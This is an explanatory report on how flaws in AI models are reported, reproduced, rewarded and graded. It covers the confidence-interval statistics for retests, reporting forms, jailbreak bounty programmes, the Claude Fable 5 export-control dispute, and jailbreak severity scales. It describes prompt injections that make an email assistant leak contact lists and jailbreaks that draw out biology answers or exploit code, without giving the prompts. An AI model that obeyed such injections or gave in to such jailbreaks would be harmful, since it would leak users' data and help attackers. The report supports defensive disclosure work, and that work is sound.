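The researcher's message worked in 14% of her tries, which is too rare for some programmes. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety flaws in March that covers prompt injection by third parties only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Such a threshold saves engineers from investigating flukes, but it is a poor guide to danger when an attack is easy to repeat. Someone who sent the message to 10,000 users of the assistant could expect to get about 1,400 contact lists.

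The true rate could also be well above or below 14%, because 50 tries is a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. If *k* is the number of successes, *n* the number of tries, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k+\frac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

With 7 leaks in 50 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate runs from about 7% to 26%. If many researchers ran this experiment and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. So an engineer who repeats the test 50 times and sees four or eleven leaks has no reason to think the researcher exaggerated.

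The developer then tells the researcher that it has fixed the flaw. She runs the same message another 50 times, and the contact list never leaks. This is good evidence that something has improved, because if the leak rate had stayed the same, the chance that all seven leaks would fall in the first 50 runs is about 0.6%.

But it is weak evidence that the flaw has gone. With no successes, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end simplifies to

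$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

which for 50 tries is 3.84 divided by 53.84, or about 7%. A fix that had only cut the leak rate from 14% to 2% would still produce 50 clean tries in a row 36% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the researcher would need 381 tries without a single leak. At a 1% rate, the attacker with 10,000 targets would still get about 100 contact lists, so the developer of a widely used product may want a lower limit than that.

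The Wilson interval is a better choice here than the standard textbook interval, which adds a margin on each side of the observed rate. If there are no leaks, that margin is zero, so the textbook method gives a leak rate of exactly 0% whether there were five tries or 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both methods on simulated data and found that the textbook interval was too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 tries, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compared methods for small evaluations, also chose Wilson for yes-or-no results.

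Running 381 tries is easy to automate, but a person or program has to judge each result. That is simple in the email case, where the contact list either arrived or didn't, but much harder when the flaw is a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which repeated requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when another model graded the answers, and 42% on an informal manual review. A developer and a researcher who grade the same outputs differently could therefore disagree about whether a fix worked. Participants at DEF CON had no tool for labelling outputs themselves, and McGregor and colleagues thought adding one would have helped more than any other change.

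### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Sending the same message in a new session each time, with the same settings, comes close to meeting these assumptions. Repeating the message within one conversation does not, because the model can see its earlier answers and may become more likely to repeat them.

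The assumption also fails if the researcher mixes several versions of the message. Suppose she tried five versions ten times each, and the contact list leaked seven times with one version and never with the other four. The overall rate is still 14%, but an attacker who knew this would use the version that works 70% of the time, so her report should give the results for each version separately.

Treating related tries as independent can make an interval far too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, ran repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history. Accounting for this dependence widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. The correction for a flaw report could be larger or smaller, depending on how much the results vary between versions of the input.

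The retest has the same limitation. If the original message fails 381 times in a row, the researcher knows that it rarely works any more, but the developer may have trained the model to recognise that message and little else. She can also test new versions of the message that the developer has not seen, and if a few of them still work, the fix was too narrow.

### When the model changes before the retest

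Even a careful retest shows whether a fix worked only if nothing else has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models through an API. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that keeps a customer on one fixed version, and only two publish a full list of which version each general name currently points to. A researcher who tests a model under a general name in March and again in May may be testing two different models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

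A fixed version name helps, but it usually identifies only the model. The company can change the filters, the standing instructions or the way it routes requests without changing the name. Turning down the randomness in a model's answers reduces variation within a version but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, does not guarantee that the same version will be available later. They found no company that published enough for an outsider to confirm that it was serving the model it had evaluated. One person did the scoring behind this finding, though a co-author audited the evidence.

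For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, for more than four months. They looked for shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to a single piece of text, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The study didn't establish what changed in each case, and a small shift in probabilities may not affect any safeguard. But the results suggest that a researcher who waits three months to retest has a real chance of testing a changed model.

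If the researcher with the email assistant gets 381 tries without a leak, the fix may have worked, or an unrelated update may have made the model worse at following any instructions. In the second case, the flaw might return with the next update. If the old version is still available, she can run the message on both versions on the same day. If the old version still leaks contact lists at about the original rate, the difference probably comes from the new model. If neither version leaks them, the developer may have added a filter in front of both or changed something she can't see.

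The developer can answer most questions about a fix because it knows what it changed. It could tell the person who reported the flaw the version and date of the fix, and whether the fix is in the model or in a filter. That person would then also know what to test again after the next update.

### Twelve forms for the same report

The information a developer needs is fairly predictable, but the forms that collect it vary. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields. The table compares six of them with the new FLARE-AI form. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and companies handle security vulnerabilities, CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and MITRE ATLAS collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

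| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI products | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The number of fields in a form is only a rough guide to how much information it collects. OpenAI's seven-field form covers 11 of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while its separate form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields and covers eight. A researcher who already knows what to include can write a good report in a single open text box.

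Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine provide some way to make a flaw public. Only Google's and CERT's forms include a question about whether the flaw is already public or about to be, although recipients consider this important. Most of the forms also collect only the model's name, or leave the version and access route to an open text box, so an engineer may have to ask the reporter for details before starting work.

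### Short forms and detailed reports

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found.

Researchers warned that a long form with many compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting, but developers wanted enough detail to find the right session, send the report to the right team and meet their legal duties. Some developers asked for the reporter's country because of European law. Academics objected to questions that an outsider often can't answer, such as whether a flaw came from the training data or from the model's standing instructions.

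FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both sides by giving different people different questions. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The third checks for child sexual abuse material, which the system won't accept and directs to the proper authorities. The answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting a false medical answer doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. Reporters can choose "unknown" when they can't identify the system, and can leave out their contact details. The finished report can go to several organisations at once.

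This is a sensible way to keep the form short, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A technical appendix to the paper makes it optional to include the steps to reproduce a flaw and the statistics on its frequency, so the researcher with the email assistant could submit a complete report without mentioning the 50 tries. If she reported anonymously and left no address, a developer couldn't ask her for the missing details. The paper is also inconsistent about what is compulsory. The appendix includes something to identify the reporter among the core required fields, although the team had made contact details optional, and another passage gives the number of required fields as six to eight.

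Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. The team corrected confusing terms and missing options found in trial sessions, but the sessions did not test whether developers could reproduce more flaws from the new reports than from the old ones. The team also consulted mostly North American and European organisations.

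The system has had little real use to learn from so far. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it at its launch in July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Once more organisations are connected, the team could compare how often developers reproduce a flaw from the six required fields alone with how often they do so from a fuller report. If developers mostly can't reproduce flaws from the short reports, researchers will have spent more time answering follow-up questions than they saved by filling in fewer fields.

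## Bounty programmes for generative models

A bug bounty offers to pay outside researchers for finding and documenting flaws in a developer's product, which can mean running an attack 50 times, recording every result and writing up the steps. The developer has to decide who can take part, which products and flaws count, what a researcher has to achieve, how much she earns, and who gets the money when two people report the same flaw. Developers have made these choices so differently that a jailbreak can earn $50,000 in one programme and nothing in another.

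### The parts of a bounty

OpenAI has run a public Safety Bug Bounty since March 2026, mainly to find ways attackers could use its agents to harm users. It pays for reports of prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, and of agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. It also pays for reports of flaws that expose its confidential information or let people get around account bans. The programme excludes jailbreaks.

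A flaw of the right kind must also meet other conditions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, an attacker must be able to use the flaw to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to address it. OpenAI explained that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Researchers must also own any account they target in their tests. The researcher whose email assistant leaked a contact list in 14% of tries used her own accounts, but she would miss OpenAI's 50% threshold. She might also struggle to recommend a fix, because she can't see the assistant's standing instructions or filters.

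Payment usually depends on severity, but companies don't always explain how they calculate it. Piao and colleagues found that 69% of the AI vendors' policies that mention AI describe how the vendor evaluates rewards, compared with 56% of those that don't. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a universal jailbreak earns up to $35,000. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set the exact sum, paying more when the model's harmful answers are more detailed and accurate.

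A programme's rule on duplicates affects how long people keep looking for flaws. In its 2025 biology challenges, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, so a second researcher with a different method could not count on being paid. Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak, which gives people a reason to continue after the first success. But it does not define "novel". One aim of its programme is to collect jailbreaks that are already public, and it is unclear whether someone who reports one of those gets paid.

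Many companies use a platform, usually HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to publish the rules, collect reports and handle payments, but the company may judge the reports itself. OpenAI's safety and security teams, for example, triage submissions to its Safety Bug Bounty and can move reports between that programme and the company's security bounty. Piao and colleagues counted 35 AI vendors that run a bounty without a platform. Ten vendors had private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see, so an outsider who finds a flaw in one of their products can't tell whether it would have earned a reward.

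### From security bugs to universal jailbreaks

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty on 11 April 2023, more than three months before it signed the White House commitments. It was an ordinary security bounty, offering between $200 and $20,000 through Bugcrowd. TechTarget quoted its rules, which put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it verifiably affected the security of a covered service. Researchers could report exposed API keys, the credentials that let software use OpenAI's models. Issues that would earn nothing included jailbreaks, hallucinations and getting the model to write malicious code, according to a list reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*.

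Google and Microsoft extended their existing bounty programmes to cover AI flaws. Extending a programme costs little because the company already has people to triage reports, and the rewards need not be low. Rewards were higher for AI flaws than for conventional ones in nine of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, and lower in four.

In August 2024, Anthropic expanded its bounty programme to cover an unreleased safety system. It gave selected researchers early access and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. Applications closed eight days after the announcement. Anthropic had already been paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios therefore probably overstated the case in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model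 flaws* (2024), which reported that no tech company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who discovered safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

Anthropic also wrote that the challenge was in line with the White House commitments. This is evidence of how one signatory understood the fourth commitment, whose wording arguably allowed the company to pay only for security vulnerabilities.

In a challenge like this, the company lists dangerous questions that the model should refuse, and a jailbreak counts as universal if it gets the model to answer all of them. This partly addresses Google's objection that jailbreaks may be endless and hard to tell apart, because a company that pays only for universal jailbreaks doesn't have to put a price on thousands of odd outputs. It still has to decide whether two successful methods are really the same, and it may not know how to fix the flaw.

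OpenAI adopted the design the following year. It opened its first biology bounty, which covered only ChatGPT agent, on 17 July, and testing began twelve days later (OpenAI, 2025). A researcher had to find one prompt that would get answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry, starting each time from a clean chat. The first to do so would get $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would get $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which opened in August, offered the same prizes for the same task on a new model, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering the company's moderation system.

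A jailbreak is much less likely to get answers to every question on a long list than on a short one. If it has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, and the results are independent, it would succeed on all ten questions 11% of the time and on all five questions of a shorter list 33% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. Under the same assumptions, this would triple the chance of success, although OpenAI could have chosen harder questions, and the model had changed. The programme also accepted only attacks made through the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT didn't count.

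These challenges were short, with a few weeks or months between opening and the application deadline. Both companies now run ongoing programmes. Under Anthropic's current rules, dated March 2026, accepted researchers can submit jailbreaks at any time. OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 challenge into a private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000.

Mozilla runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' models. In their comparison of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues list it as accepting reports about any developer's systems. Its form has ten fields, nine of them compulsory, and asks which tactic the researcher used. 0DIN does not allow anonymous reports. It shares findings with other organisations and offers a way to publish them.

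If a company refuses jailbreak reports, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on its model may be able to sell it to an outside buyer such as Mozilla. But Mozilla can't retrain the company's model or read its logs, so it has to test the flaw from the outside, much as the researcher did, and then persuade the company to act. The company may have excluded jailbreaks because it didn't think they were worth fixing, and Mozilla's payment to the researcher doesn't change that.

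### The programmes open in late 2026

OpenAI now runs three bounties with very different rewards. The latest increase for security vulnerabilities, reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), applies to exceptional critical findings. OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty without giving any amounts, but Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gave the maximum as $7,500. Press reports put the top reward in Google's programme at either $20,000 or $30,000, depending on whether they included bonuses.

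| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | Top reward | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | Anyone | $172,000 with bonuses | Since April 2023 |
| OpenAI, safety | Abuse of agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Anyone | $7,500 | Since March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Ongoing since July 2026 |
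| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Ongoing, under rules of March 2026 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change or leak a victim's data, or steal a model | Anyone | $30,000 with bonuses | Since October 2025 |

OpenAI has two public programmes, and the maximum reward for a flaw that turns an agent against its user is less than a twentieth of the maximum for a security vulnerability. Companies reserve top rewards for the worst flaws, so the maximums are a poor guide to what most people earn, but the gap is still striking. A stolen tax return does the same damage to its owner whether the thief broke into a server or hid instructions for an agent on a web page. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, but it may pay less for prompt injections because it expects them to be easier to find or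 harder to fix.

Biology is the only field in which either OpenAI or Anthropic has a standing offer to pay for jailbreaks. Both companies' published rules are narrower than AI Frontiers' description of their bounties, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2024 challenge covered all four types of weapon and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later challenge that offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of filters against these weapons. The company's current programme covers only biological threats. OpenAI's ten questions of 2025 included chemistry, but its 2026 programmes mention only biology. Anthropic accepts reports of cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne but doesn't pay for them.

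Neither company has explained why it dropped the other subjects. They may think a jailbreak could do the most harm in biology. A narrow challenge is also easier to grade, since the company needs experts in only one field to judge whether an answer is accurate. But a researcher who finds a way to get chemical weapons advice from either company's models no longer has the paid reporting route that existed in 2025.

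Researchers also need to check which model a bounty covers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but at the end of October its public announcement of the biology programme still named GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. The company tells participants about changes directly, so it may have added Astra without announcing it. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of Claude that always matches its latest, most advanced model and the filters in front of it, so they don't have to work out which version to attack or pay for thousands of failed attempts.

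### Published results

The fullest results come from Anthropic's 2024 challenge, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype set of filters around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could use any technique. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

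Going by Google's figures, the first year of its AI rewards led to roughly two dozen product changes. These figures can't be used to estimate what a jailbreak bounty would find, because Google didn't accept jailbreaks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes any results in the public description of its standing biology programme. When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, it had already run challenges on three products over the previous year. It did not disclose in the announcement how many people had taken part, whether anyone had won, how much it had paid or what it had fixed. OpenAI could have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted more people to try, or because people had succeeded and it wanted more such findings.

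OpenAI has disclosed more about some flaws for which it paid no bounty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI said some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its filters. It also measured and improved its monitoring using a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had discovered. OpenAI published all this without revealing how any of the attacks worked, so the need to keep methods secret can't fully explain why its bounty announcements leave out similar information.

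It would be particularly useful to know what happens to a jailbreak after a company pays for it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested the new model against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. If these include jailbreaks from the bounties, one payment could help protect every later model. Otherwise, OpenAI might pay for a method, block it in GPT-5.6, and find it working again in a later release.

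### What it means when nobody wins

The result of Anthropic's challenge is evidence that its prototype was hard to break. Participants knew which answers they needed, had two months to get them, and could each earn up to $15,000. Many presumably tried the methods circulating at the time, so if a well-known trick had worked on all ten questions, somebody would probably have found it.

But 3,000 hours is less than it sounds. Divided among 183 people, it comes to about 16 hours each. Suppose that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and that on average it takes 1,000 hours to find one. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would then be

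$$e^{-3000/1000}\approx 0.05$$

The result gives fairly strong grounds to reject an average below 1,000 hours, but not one above it. Five people working full time for eight weeks would put in 1,600 hours, which would give them about an 80% chance of success if the average were 1,000. A criminal group or a government could easily pay for that much work. The calculation is rough, because an expert's hour is worth far more than a beginner's and people get better with practice. Both factors also make it harder to extrapolate from the volunteers to a determined attacker.

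The results of a challenge also depend on how winning is defined. A participant who got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would not have found a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's rule, but might have obtained most of the information that the filters were meant to block. Publishing how many questions each participant got through would therefore be more informative than reporting only that nobody finished. A company could also make a challenge unwinnable by accident if it included a question that the model can't answer even without safeguards. No jailbreak could extract that answer, so the filters would look better than they are. The company can check for this by putting the same questions to a version of the model with no safeguards.

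A filter could also stop every participant by refusing too many requests, so readers need to know how often it refused ordinary questions during the same period and whether the company relaxed it before release. Anthropic tested a prototype, so the result may not apply to the filters customers use now.

People who already had a working jailbreak and wanted to use or sell it had little reason to enter the challenge, and the same was true of researchers who wanted to publish their methods. A challenge can therefore end without a winner even though people outside it know how to break the system. A standing programme has the same limitation, but because it stays open, researchers can use it to report techniques that nobody had thought of when the original challenge ended.

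### What the payments achieve

The case for paying people to report flaws is strongest in ordinary software. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bounties increase the number of vulnerabilities reported, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the model-flaw programmes described here. Anthropic's challenge, in which 183 people attacked one system, suggests that money, or the challenge itself, can attract a good deal of effort, since few developers could ask that many employees to do the same.

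It was also very cheap. If one participant had won the full $15,000, that would have come to about $5 for each hour the group spent, and the other 182 would have received nothing for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's current terms also allow it to keep and use everything participants submit, including in its research and model development, without owing them anything further. Failed attempts can help a company train its filters or, as Anthropic does, test whether its monitoring notices an attack. People who join on these terms must either be confident of winning or want something besides the money, such as practice, reputation or free access to the model.

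AI Frontiers cites an argument by Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. This is a plausible reason to pay, but the article doesn't include any prices, so readers can't judge from it whether $35,000 is enough. A jailbreak is also easy to copy, so a dishonest researcher could sell it and then report it for the bounty. The company would still benefit, because the report would let it fix the flaw and make the buyer's copy worthless. A bounty probably has the most influence on people who don't want to deal with criminals but wouldn't work for free.

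Any offer of money also attracts people who haven't found anything, as Google discovered with its open-source bounty. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires flaws to be reproducible and have clear fixes, which should discourage some invalid reports. The biology programmes admit only applicants the companies have accepted, which also lets Anthropic limit who sees the list of harmful questions it shows participants.

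Screening and secrecy also keep out some of the people the companies need. Participants in both biology programmes must sign confidentiality agreements. AI Frontiers found that most reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were critical. People objected that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work, and that everyone else had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One commenter with a close interest in the subject thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many good researchers stayed away, and the companies haven't published how many people applied. Researchers can also use these skills in competitions, including one with $300,000 in prizes that Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

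The larger risk is that researchers look only for flaws that earn a bounty. OpenAI currently pays up to $50,000 for a biology jailbreak and nothing for a chemistry one, although a model that explains how to make a nerve agent would also be dangerous. Even within biology, participants have good reason to focus on the questions they know the company will use. They may find a method that works on those five or ten questions but fails on others, and miss one that works on most biology questions but fails on the last one in the list. A company could reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret and using them only to check the winning entries.

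The all-or-nothing target can also delay reports. Suppose a researcher's jailbreak gets answers to four of OpenAI's five questions. OpenAI may, at its discretion, give her a smaller award if she reports it now, but she can claim the full $50,000 if she waits and gets the fifth answer. Until she reports it, the model will keep answering the four questions for anyone who finds the same method. OpenAI could remove most of the reason to wait by publishing a fixed payment for each question and letting her claim the rest if she completes the set later.

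## Severity grading and the right to publish

Once a developer has confirmed a jailbreak, someone has to decide how serious it is and who may hear about it. The severity grade affects how quickly engineers respond and, in a bounty program, how much the researcher earns. If the researcher can publish her findings, outsiders can judge whether the developer's response was good enough. AI companies have no agreed way of making either decision, and in June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

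### What software scores leave out

Companies usually grade ordinary security vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can reach and use the weakness, and how much an attack would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read and rewrite a hospital's records would score near the top.

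The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's impact by the harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a chatbot may harm none of these. Its danger depends on what the attacker can do with the advice and whether it was available elsewhere, which CVSS doesn't measure.

CVSS also has shortcomings for ordinary software. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is open to the internet, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The setting matters at least as much for jailbreaks, because the same trick is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's servers than on one that answers customers' questions about refunds.

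### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block help with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using either model, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic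 couldn't reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

What happened just before the order is less certain. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites administration officials who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June, and that the government tried in tense calls to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic disputed one detail, that its chief executive had been unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, and called the order "disproportionate". CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, but doesn't name the companies.

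CNAS quoted Anthropic as calling the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the company had seen only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions could be true, because Anthropic was talking about how much the jailbreak unlocked and the administration was talking about who had reported it.

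Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had only given access to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the claim it was testing had led to the loss of its newest products.

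There is less evidence from outsiders. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted a passage saying that Anthropic showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, and that she told a journalist the company was not paying her. He also quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs.

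Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop reported 99.9%.) The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which makes the model less useful to some defenders. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

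The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as GovConWire reported, but he did not assess the jailbreak in his statement. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the Trump administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

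### Grading a jailbreak step by step

Anthropic responded by starting work on a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan also included a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic soon published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which has four criteria and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

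| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
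| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for example when a jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, has no near-term fix, or becomes more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

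Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell. The grader first scores capability gain, which compares the result with what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the score is zero. Under Anthropic's rules, a zero here ends the scoring, and the grader records CJS-0 without considering the other three criteria, even if the jailbreak works on the first try and is widely available online.

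If a model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the grader would have gone on to score the other criteria. That jailbreak would get a higher level than a later one that finds the same flaw, because attackers had no other way to find it at the time. Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale, CJS-4, include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

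By this method, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic has in effect made its defence in the Fable 5 dispute the first step of its grading system. That is convenient for the company, but also a reasonable place to start. CNAS proposed its own four criteria while the model was still offline, and one of them is similar: whether the jailbreak unlocks anything previously out of reach.

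Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools has a drawback. As ordinary models improve, a jailbreak of the same power gets a lower grade. That grade correctly measures what an attacker gains from one more jailbreak, but a run of low grades could also mean that dangerous help has become easy to get everywhere. A developer's own products also count as existing tools, and five of the eight models Anthropic named in its comparison were its own.

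Discoverability is harder to defend as part of a permanent grade. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on this criterion, but the same technique would get the full score if she published it. That makes sense when a developer is deciding what to fix immediately, but less so in a record of how well the safeguards worked, because a confidentiality agreement could lower the grade of a jailbreak that someone else might soon discover.

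Other proposals measure different things. CNAS would consider whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, throughout a conversation, or during a long task that the model carries out by itself. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' models, puts more weight on how many developers a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

$$10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD)$$

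where *BV* is the share of tested vendors affected, *BM* is the share of tested models affected, *RT* measures how easily the technique transfers to other subjects, and *FD* measures the quality of the harmful output. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak with full marks for transfer and output scores 10 if it works on every model tested, but only 6.65 if it works on one vendor in five and one model in ten. The CJS scale has no criterion for the number of developers affected, so the two systems could rank the same pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders.

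Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. It would prefer a scale run by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The objection applies regardless of his role, because a company can choose the comparison tools and score jailbreaks of its own models even when the criteria are public.

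### Embargoes and confidentiality agreements

A time-limited embargo gives the developer time to respond before the researcher publishes. Anthropic applies this approach to flaws it finds in other organisations' software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out, unless there is a compelling security reason not to.

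Anthropic sets no date after which researchers can publish flaws they find in its own products. In its ordinary security bounty, it says it fully supports their right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody until it confirms in writing that they can. Without an end date, researchers depend on the goodwill of the company, which could decide not to reply. The rules for jailbreaks vary even more.

| What the researcher finds | When she may publish | Whether she may tell other affected developers |
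|---|---|---|
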